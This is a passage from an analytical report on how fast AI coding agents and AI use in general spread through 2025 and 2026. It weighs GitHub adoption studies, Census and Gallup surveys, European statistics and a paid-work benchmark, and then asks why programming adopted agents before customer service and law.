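Agents also leave traces that anyone can count. Many programmers keep their code on GitHub. They save changes in units called commits and often propose them to a project in a pull request, which someone can review before merging. Some agents sign their commits, and many projects contain a file of instructions for agents.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of 63 coding agents. The sample excluded copies of other projects, and each project had at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and 10 stars (bookmarks from users) and had been active in the three months before late August 2025. By 21 February 2026, 15,467 projects had agent files or settings that mentioned agents, and another 12,951 had only agent commits or pull requests. Together, these projects make up 22.20 percent of the sample.

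The higher estimate, 28.66 percent, allows for agent use that left no visible trace. Only 61 percent of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If the same share holds among projects that used agents but had no such files, the 12,951 identified by their commits represent about 21,220. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation, since nobody can observe the missing projects.

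False positives are a smaller problem for the study by Robbes and colleagues than its definition of adoption. When they checked about 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand, they found eight commits and one pull request that they had wrongly attributed to agents, plus a few percent of borderline cases. But a single trace of agent use makes a project an adopter for good, even if its programmers tried an agent once and gave up. Among projects with visible agent commits, the median share of commits made with an agent was 6.7 percent. The study therefore measures how many projects have used agents much better than it measures how much they use them.

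Growth in the number of adopters sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic first released Claude Code, and again in mid-May, when several companies launched agents. Growth slowed from September to December, then rose sharply at the start of 2026. The slowdown may partly result from how the projects were chosen, because any that became inactive after August could no longer adopt an agent, but the later rise happened despite this.

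*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) includes a second count of nearly the same projects, in which estimated adoption had reached 26.46 to 32.89 percent by early April. The lower estimate had risen by about 3 percentage points a month since February, compared with an average of 1.6 a month since January 2025.

That may not be a break, because an S-curve also gets steeper as it leaves the bottom. From February to April, the log-odds of adoption rose at a rate of about 2 a year. They must have risen at least that fast on average over the previous year, unless more than 4 percent of the projects already used agents in early March 2025. That is unlikely, because Robbes and colleagues found very little use in 2024. The spring figures therefore fit a continuation of the earlier curve. They don't rule out a brief jump in January,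 for which the two studies give a graph but no monthly figures.

Agent use was much more common in new projects. Of the 12,794 that began after August 2025 and met the same size requirements, between 71.83 and 76.15 percent showed signs of it. Among those with agent files, 41 percent used agents in more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the share among older projects. But new projects had only a few months to reach 100 commits, which is easier with an agent, so the sample probably favours agent users. Many of the projects were also tools for AI agents.

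In the new projects, the median commit that seemed to be written entirely by people added 29 lines, compared with 10 in older projects. Robbes and colleagues think it implausible that people suddenly wrote so much more, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits without being credited.

### Counting commits

Commits come closer to measuring depth. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories (stores of code, usually one for each project) and found 315,426 projects with at least one AI-attributed commit between December 2025 and April 2026. Within those projects, AI's share of commits, excluding those by routine bots, rose from 1.6 percent in December to 6.7 percent in March.

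The denominator makes this fourfold rise hard to interpret. It leaves out every project in which nobody visibly used an agent, so agents' share of all commits was lower. It also includes projects that started using agents only in February or March, whose December commits were all human. Suppose 100 projects each make 100 commits a month, and 25 of them adopt an agent in each month from December to March. If agents make 7 percent of an adopter's commits, agents' share of all the projects' commits rises from 1.75 percent in December to 7 percent in March. Steady adoption alone can thus produce almost the same rise as in the census.

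The number of agent commits didn't obviously jump either. Khosravani and Mockus put the number at about 320,000 a month by mid-2025 and only somewhat higher at its peak that winter. Claude Code's average rose from about 106,000 a month in its first eight months to 177,000 between December and April. However, their collection was still missing many recent commits, so the true increase was probably larger.

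The detection methods make few false identifications but miss a lot. In samples checked by hand, identifications based on agents' own accounts were always correct, and those based on signatures in commit messages were correct about 90 percent of the time in the latest data. But searching for Anthropic's account alone found only one in thirty of the Claude commits that all the methods found combined.

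Coding agents also differ in where their work can be identified. OpenAI's Codex accounted for 814,522 pull requests in another dataset but only 843 commits in this one, because merging its work into a project usually removes its signature. Claude Code had many commits and few pull requests. A programmer who switched from Codex to Claude Code would therefore seem, in the commit data, to have started using AI, even if the amount of AI work stayed the same.

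### A forecast of 20 percent

The most widely quoted figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 5 February 2026) estimated that Claude Code was writing 4 percent of public commits on GitHub. The firm expected it to write more than 20 percent of all daily commits by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of Anthropic's business, and the freely available part of the article doesn't explain how the firm counted the commits.

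Anthropic also cited the estimate and said the share had doubled in a month. At that rate, it would have passed 20 percent by May. The forecast required it to double only about every four and a half months.

There is no direct count of Claude Code's share in late 2026, but other figures allow a rough check. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* tracks commits and pull requests on public GitHub that carry an agent's signature. Claude Code accounted for 77 percent of the 136.1 million recorded by 28 August (Amplifying) and 83 percent of the 225.8 million recorded by 1 December (Amplifying), so it added about 26 million a month between those dates.

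GitHub users made 2.5 billion contributions to public repositories in the year to September, or about 208 million a month (@IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese summary of GitHub's annual report). Claude Code's 26 million would be about 13 percent of that monthly average. But activity was much higher by the autumn. If public contributions grew as fast as pushes (uploads of one or more commits), Claude Code's share was closer to 6 percent.

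Both results are well below the forecast, but neither is conclusive. Contributions include more than commits, and Amplifying misses some of Claude's work because it counts only what is signed. Amplifying also warns that its larger estimates can vary by 30 to 40 percent between runs, so the difference between two of them is very uncertain. With less than a month left, the forecast looks more likely to be wrong than right.

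Samples of pull requests don't show growth in the autumn. Amplifying found signs of an agent in 21 percent of 600 recent public pull requests in August and in 17.8 percent of 1,990 in December. The difference could be due to chance. These samples are weak evidence about Claude Code, since most of its visible work is in commits.

### Whether the models themselves jumped

The improvement on standard tests was ordinary. SWE-bench Verified measures how often a model fixes real software bugs. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent, compared with 77.9 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 77.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released in September (Kanchwala (2025), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*). Opus 4.5 failed about a sixth less often than Sonnet 4.5.

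On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Opus 4.5 scored 152, four points above Sonnet 4.5 and one below Gemini 3 Pro. On an index of coding tests, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored 62 and Opus 4.5 scored 60 (*OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*). Yet few of the programmers who described a breakthrough credited Gemini. Either the tests didn't measure what made the other models useful, or something besides the models contributed to the breakthrough.

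METR measures progress by how long a person would take to do the tasks that models can complete. A participant in *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* had an AI model write a statistical test for breaks in METR's trend. The test found a break at Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, when the doubling time for task length fell from about eight months to five, and none after that. But the data ended in December 2025 and included almost nothing from after the November releases, so the test had little chance of finding a break there.

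A modest gain on short tests can make a big difference on long jobs. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported 50 to 75 percent fewer errors when the model used tools and built software. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so this result can't be taken as typical, but a gain of that size could move many jobs past the adoption threshold. Willison explains the change in a similar way, saying that models improved gradually until they crossed an "invisible capability line".

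### Other explanations

Several good models came out at about the same time, so it is hard to credit any one of them. Karpathy named both Claude and Codex. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could condense its earlier work in a new way, which let it continue jobs that would otherwise have exceeded its memory. The growth in the project data wasn't limited to Claude Code either. In the older projects, the number of Claude Code users grew by at least 22 percent between late February and early April, while the number using Copilot, GitHub's own agent, grew by about 15 percent. Use of Codex and Cursor had also picked up at the start of the year.

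The harness changed too. On the day it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave Claude Code a better planning mode and a desktop version that could run several sessions at once. In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, Nathan Lambert, who had used coding agents heavily for months, wrote that the big improvement seemed to come at least several weeks after the model, and he suspected a small product change was the cause. The model stayed the same during those weeks, so this is useful evidence that the harness mattered. But Lambert might also have been getting better at using Claude Code, or trying harder tasks.

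The price of the strongest Claude model fell by two thirds (*Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*). Anthropic also removed the Opus-specific limits and gave higher-paying subscribers about the same allowance for Opus as they had previously had for the weaker Sonnet. One customer said that earlier Opus models had been too expensive for most work. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from people using a top model all day for the first time. But the lower price came with the release, so its effects still count as effects of the upgrade.

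Fowler adds that the Christmas break gave busy programmers time to experiment. That fits the timing of the rise in early 2026 and perhaps Lambert's delay, but it doesn't explain Ford's experience in November, before the break. A holiday alone also would not have kept people using agents into the spring.

The use of coding agents probably spread through imitation. Ashworth tried agents again because he had heard other programmers say that agents were transforming the field. In late December Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and hearing this from a famous engineer gives others a reason to catch up. The January rise could be a delayed effect of the November releases, as in the imitation model, where use climbs slowly for months before it surges.

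Programmers may also have been catching up with what older models could already do. Karpathy thought he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools of the previous year, and called his failure to do so a "skill issue". Anthropic's figures support this. The time Claude Code worked without interruption, apparently measured on its longest runs, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months (TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls*). Anthropic found that new models alone didn't account for the rise, and that models could still handle more autonomy than users gave them.

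None of these studies separates the causes by comparing programmers who received a new model with similar ones who kept the old one.

### The larger surge of mid-2026

Use of coding agents grew far more in the following months. @IT reports that activity on GitHub rose from January 2026 and surged around June. Agents started 17 percent of pull requests in March and more than 40 percent, or about 110 million, in September. These figures are much higher than Amplifying's partly because they cover private repositories and GitHub can use its own records to detect agents.

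Pull requests in which GitHub detected no agent also increased, from about 90 million in March to perhaps 165 million in September. Agents that left no trace probably made some of these. Agents may also have given people more to do, since each new program needs corrections and additions.

The commit figures are even more dramatic but less reliable. GitHub's monthly total was 1.4 billion in April, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. At the April-to-August growth rate, the rise from 2.9 to 7.4 billion would have taken five months instead of one. But GitHub's total for the year to September was 34.3 billion (Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*), so the other 11 months averaged about 2.4 billion. That is hard to reconcile with 1.4 billion in April and less than 3 billion in August. GitHub may have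 changed how it counts commits, and some of the September jump may not be real.

Commit counts also overstate the growth in work, because an agent can save its changes after every small step. In September 2026 programmers and agents merged nearly four times as many pull requests as a year earlier, while commits had grown more than fivefold (Kumari, in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*).

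The quality of agents' work seems to have kept up, at least by one measure. In February, projects merged 83 percent of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, and about 86 percent of others. By September, the rate for agents had risen to 90 percent, while the rate for others had not changed. The rise could reflect better code or less careful review.

GitHub links the surge to better models, to agents that can keep track of a job for several days and direct other agents, and to the option of running agents on remote computers. No single release stands out. Among Copilot users who chose their own model between July and October, no model received as much as a quarter of the requests, and most people used more than one.

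Anthropic's engineers also used coding agents much more after the winter. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and in the second quarter the average engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024 (Dagens' *AI is now writing 80% of Anthropic's code*). Claude's success rate on complex, open-ended coding problems rose by 50 percentage points to 76 percent by mid-2026. Anthropic has an interest in reporting large gains, and few other firms know its agents as well. But if the figures are even roughly right, the gains after Opus 4.5 were much larger than those that came with its release.

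### Applying the five tests

The table gives a verdict on each test for a regime change, for the winter of 2025–26 and for the later surge.

| Test | After the November releases | Mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size against the earlier trend | Passed by some individuals, unproven for programmers in general | Probably passed, but the monthly figures conflict |
| Speed | Passed by individuals, unclear for GitHub as a whole | Passed |
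| Breadth across sectors | Failed | Failed |
| Persistence | Passed | Too early to say |
| Attribution to one upgrade | Failed | Failed |

The best evidence that growth in the use of coding agents sped up sharply in the winter comes from Anthropic. In February it said that Claude Code's weekly users had doubled since 1 January and that business subscriptions had quadrupled (Amplifying). The company's revenue had been growing by about 21 percent a month, or less than 50 percent over two months. But Anthropic gave no earlier figures for Claude Code's users, whose number may already have been growing faster than revenue, and some of the new users may have switched from other agents.

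Agent use across GitHub was growing so fast that even a large rise could be on trend. Microsoft counted 83,000 agent-linked pull requests in one month and 2.3 million ten months later, in early 2026 (ETN's *Microsoftin data*). At that average rate, the number would have nearly tripled every three months without any special upgrade, so a tripling in the three months after Opus 4.5 would not have passed the size test.

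Karpathy changed how he worked within weeks, and many others seem to have done so within a few months. Across GitHub as a whole, use of coding agents kept growing from January to September, which looks more like an acceleration with several bursts than a single quick move to a new level.

Within software, adoption was broad. Robbes and colleagues found coding agents in old and new projects, in most programming languages and in large organisations. Among the 20 organisations they compared, the share of projects with agent files ranged from 2 percent at HashiCorp to 26 percent at Microsoft and 100 percent at ioBroker. But about half of the tool calls through Anthropic's API were for software engineering, while customer service, sales and finance each accounted for only a few percent. Even in September 2026, agents wrote less than 3 percent of pull requests in public repositories related to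 health care, mining or agriculture. The coding surge didn't reach most sectors, although other evidence is needed to judge how much agents were used for work outside software.

The winter's change clearly lasted. Agent use was still growing ten months after the November releases, and projects were accepting more of the agents' work. The mid-2026 surge cannot yet meet the half-year standard, because it began around June and the detailed figures end in September.

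The weakest part of the case for a November jump is attributing it to the new models. Programmers' accounts make it likely that these models brought some adoption forward, and the evidence is strongest for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 was released with a lower price, looser limits and a better harness, in the same month as three rivals and shortly before a holiday, so the effect of the model itself is hard to separate out. The events of that winter are good evidence that programmers can quickly hand over much more of their work, but they only weakly support the claim that one upgrade was enough to cause this.

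## How AI use has spread across firms and workers

AI use across the economy grew steadily through 2026, without a change as abrupt as the one many programmers described. Statistical agencies and pollsters now ask firms and workers about AI every few weeks or months, so they would probably have noticed if most office workers had changed their habits as suddenly as Karpathy did. But most of their questions measure how widely firms and workers use AI rather than how intensively. One of the best-known series appeared to jump in November 2025, when the new coding models came out, but for a reason unrelated to any model.

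### The Census Bureau's business survey

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. From September 2023, the survey asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent at first to about 10 percent by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The log-odds of use grew by about 0.5 a year, half as fast as hybrid corn spread in Iowa and more than three times as fast as electric motors spread in factories.

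On 17 November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking whether a firm used AI "in any of its business functions" instead. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives the old and new questions. The share of firms answering yes jumped to 17.3 percent, whereas growth at the earlier pace would have added less than one percentage point since September. Anyone who missed the new wording would have seen 15 months of growth at once, a day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro and a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

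The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the step to firms that used AI for marketing, administration or finance, uses that the old question left out. In Europe, where surveys cover both kinds of use, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as for production. At the same ratio, 34 percent of US firms would already have been using AI in early 2025, twice the share the Bureau found with its broader question at the end of the year. The European questionnaire lists eight specific technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would overlook when answering a general question.

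The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The new question asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note giving the former name, and included new examples. The share saying yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, while "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. The timing makes confusion over the new name the most likely explanation for the rise in "do not know" answers, though nobody has established this.

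Between these two changes, the Bureau asked the same question in 24 surveys. Each business answers once every twelve weeks, so six consecutive surveys cover the full sample. The next table shows the average for each six-survey round, calculated from the figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Round | Average share of firms using AI | Rise since the previous round |
| --- | --- | --- |
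| November 2025 to January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| Late January to mid-April | 18.9% | 1.0 points |
| Late April to mid-July | 20.8% | 1.9 points |
| Mid-July to early October | 23.3% | 2.5 points |

Growth in log-odds was slowest just after the November releases, at about 0.3 a year, and then rose to about 0.6. The acceleration may be real, and it roughly coincides with the mid-2026 surge in coding agents. But growth averaged about 0.5 a year over the whole period, the same as under the old question, and no single survey stands out, with the largest rise from one survey to the next being 1.1 percentage points.

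Comparing consecutive surveys can be misleading because different businesses answer them. The share of businesses using AI fell from 18.9 percent in late January to 17.5 percent in early February, but use had probably not fallen. The businesses due to answer in February had last done so in November, when the share was 17.3 percent. The change in respondents, rather than an immediate response to new models, may also explain why the share in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1 to 21.4 percent in the fortnight when Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 came out. When the group behind the 18.1 percent figure was next due to answer, twelve weeks later, the share was 18.6 percent.

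Analysts have also mistaken such movements for a decline. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported a sharp fall in AI use at businesses with more than 250 employees, based on the old question. Under the new question, Willison's averages show use at the largest businesses rising from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

The Bureau also asks firms about their plans, which can be compared with later adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI during the winter of 2025–26 and 22 percent expected to within six months. The share reached 22 percent in August, slightly later than firms had expected. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans at the start of 2025 had also been about right. If an upgrade had caused a jump, adoption should have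 risen well above what firms had planned before its release.

### European firms

According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, the share of EU enterprises with at least ten employees that used AI was 7.7 percent in 2021, 8.1 percent in 2023, 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025 (The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025)). In log-odds, the share barely grew between 2021 and 2023, then rose by about 0.6 in 2024 and 0.5 in 2025.

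This is the clearest lasting change in trend in any of the official series. It probably reflects the arrival of generative AI, but yearly figures can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's launch from the effects of GPT-4's release a few months later and the many products other companies built in response. The figures also end too early to show any effect of the coding models.

In an October 2026 survey for the European Commission, 42 percent of small and medium-sized companies said they used AI or "algorithmic management", according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*. The difference between this figure and the earlier 20 percent is a poor measure of how much AI use grew, because algorithmic management includes software that schedules staff or tracks their performance without any AI, and the survey covered a different group of companies.

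### Workers

Surveys of workers can pick up AI use that managers don't know about. In August 2024, Bick, Blandin and colleagues added questions about generative AI to a repeated national survey of American adults (*What Work Does Generative AI Do*, 2026). The share of employed people using generative AI for their job rose from 31.0 percent in late 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The largest quarterly rise was 3.4 percentage points, to 40.7 percent in November 2025, which was too early for the new models to explain much of it. The share rose by 2.7 and then 1.8 points in the next two quarters.

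The polling company Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI at work. This table combines its quarterly results from *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026), *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% |
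| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Daily use grew by a third over these roughly nine months, while the share using AI at all grew by about 15 percent. Frequent use is a rough sign of deep use, so AI use seems to have deepened faster than it spread. But daily use rose by only one or two percentage points each quarter, much as it had in 2025.

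The share of employees who told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI jumped from 41 to 47 percent in the second quarter of 2026, after rising three points the quarter before. Kemp argues that the jump reflects real adoption by employers, because the share of employees who didn't know stayed at about one in five. Employers may have been approving tools their staff already used, since workers' own use grew hardly any faster than before. The figure was 49 percent in August, so the faster growth had not lasted.

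Larger jumps are easy to find in small groups. The share of working hours in which scientists used generative AI rose nearly fourfold across the November releases, from 3.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 10.1 percent (Bick and colleagues). But scientists are a small part of the workforce, so a few unusual respondents could have changed the figure a lot. Managers' use rose by 12 points to 61.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025, before those releases (Bick and colleagues). An analyst with enough occupations to choose from could probably find a jump near almost any model's release date.

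### How much people use AI

In May 2026, 45.2 percent of workers used generative AI, but that use took up only 6.3 percent of all working hours (Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). If users work average hours, they spend about 14 percent of their working time with AI, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week. Senior executives use it less. In a survey of nearly 6,000 of them in four countries, 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*).

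Workers' estimates of the time they save don't suggest that the typical user got much more from AI. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of all working hours saved by generative AI rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent (Bick and colleagues). That share and the share of workers using AI both rose by about a third, so the time saved per user stayed about the same. The measure may miss some of what agents do, because having an agent build something that nobody would otherwise have made doesn't save any time.

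By Amodei's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, while the share of American workers using generative AI at work grew by less than a third. The two aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic sells worldwide and was taking customers from its competitors. Still, growth in the number of users can explain at most a small part of a tenfold rise. Token traffic on OpenRouter also grew far faster than any survey's count of users, rising fivefold in the first months of 2025. Heavy users, especially programmers, probably account for much of the difference.

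Yearly revenue totals can't show whether growth changed after a particular model release, but payment records are more frequent. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, tracks the share of its business customers that pay for AI. That share was more than half in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

The share of businesses paying Anthropic began to grow much faster in early 2026, soon after the release of Opus 4.5, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the most common supplier. But the total share of businesses paying for AI kept rising steadily, so most of Anthropic's new customers were probably already paying another AI company. Some may have added Claude Code and greatly increased their use of AI, but Ramp's index wouldn't show this because it counts a business that spends $20 the same as one that spends $2 million.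 The index also leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software.

Few firms seem to have rebuilt their work around AI. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme and are probably keener on new methods than most. In 2026, 86 percent used AI, up from 77 percent a year earlier, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Those who used AI were using it for more demanding work, with the share using it for financial analysis and planning rising from 18 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2026.

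Autonomous use of AI remains rare outside programming. Among small-business workers who use AI, 64 percent use it mainly for tasks such as drafting and summarising, and 6 percent automate whole workflows with minimal human involvement (MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*). The European companies described only 2 percent of decisions as fully automated. Neither survey has an earlier figure for comparison, so autonomous use could be growing quickly.

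The effects on jobs have been small so far. In the Census Bureau's winter survey, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent, which would be useful but not abrupt. Neither survey captures the effects of the models released later in 2026.

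### A test based on paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers have already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

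At first, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the index's projects to a professional standard. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, nearly double the scores of about 21 percent it reported for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. If 21 percent was the best score in September, the best score had been rising by an average of 1.7 points a month, and the jump to 41.3 percent equaled about a year of progress at that rate. Measured in log-odds, the jump equaled less than five months of progress.

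A higher success rate might make a big difference to some clients. Suppose a project costs $200 with a freelancer and $10 to try with an agent, and the client hires the freelancer if the agent's work isn't good enough. With a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying the agent loses money even if checking its work costs nothing. At 21 percent, trying the agent saves money if the check costs less than $32, and at 41.3 percent if it costs less than about $73. The new model would make it worth trying an agent first on projects whose results cost between $32 and $73 to check. If many projects fall in that range, clients could switch to trying agents first quickly, since they need no new integration to send a project to an agent.

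There is no evidence yet on whether they have. The surveys above cover periods that ended by 1 November, before Anthropic published the score on 9 November. National surveys might miss the change anyway, because freelance projects are a small part of all work. A sudden drop in the number or price of jobs on freelance platforms in the fields the index covers would be better evidence.

The earlier rise in the index is more informative. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the best score rose about eightfold. Over nearly the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 17 to 24 percent, and the share of workers using it daily rose from 12 to 16 percent. This very large gain in the ability to do paid remote work did not produce a matching change in use within a year. But clients would still consider an agent that fails four out of five projects unreliable, so the gains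 that would change behaviour may have only just begun.

### Why programming moved first

Among small-business workers who use AI, 90 percent of those whose jobs involve writing use it for writing, and 86 percent of those who do technical or coding work use it for that work. Programmers differ from other workers less in whether they use AI than in how much work they hand over to it at once. Handing over that much is harder in other fields, such as customer service and law.

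| | Programming | Customer service | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking the result | Run the code and its tests | Read the reply, or wait for the customer's reaction | A lawyer reads the document and looks up the sources |
| What the agent needs | Files already on the programmer's computer | Customer records, orders and payment systems | Confidential documents and legal databases |
| If something goes wrong | The programmer can often undo the change | The company may owe the customer money | The lawyer may face a fine or lose a licence |

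A coding agent can run a program, read the error message and try again before a person looks at the result. People therefore spend less time checking its work and lose little time to failed attempts. Tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, and an agent can pass them all with code that nobody can maintain. But a lawyer has no comparable way to test a contract, which may look fine for years until the two sides disagree about what a clause means.

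AI companies can also use automatic checks on code to train better models, by letting a model attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that pass. So programming may be ahead both because models are better at it and because programmers can adopt them more easily. Survey data can't separate these two advantages.

Programmers were also using version control long before coding agents existed. This software records every change to a project, so an agent's mistakes are easy to reverse.

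Customer service has some of the same advantages, since its records are digital and most cases are short. It is the most common application among European companies that use AI and algorithmic management, at 47 percent. Yet it accounts for only a few percent of the tool calls through Anthropic's API. Many companies seem to use AI for customer service, but only lightly or through simpler chatbots that take few actions. One reason for caution is that a company may have to pay for what its chatbot says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund.

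Lawyers can be personally penalized for errors AI makes in their work. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A better model will invent fewer cases, but the lawyer who signs a brief must still check its citations. Gallup found that in August 2026, 24 percent of employees in professional services, which usually include law firms, used AI daily, compared with 44 percent in technology.

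Legal barriers seem to limit what people let AI do more than whether they use it. Medicine is one of the most heavily regulated fields, yet 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the last Census survey before the name change, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses. Much of this use is probably low-risk work such as writing up notes.

Tasks within a field also differ in how easily AI's work can be checked. A law firm could automatically compare every citation in a brief with a database of real cases, and an insurer could count how many customers complain again within a week. Where such checks are easy, people could hand over whole tasks to AI sooner, even in fields that otherwise change slowly.
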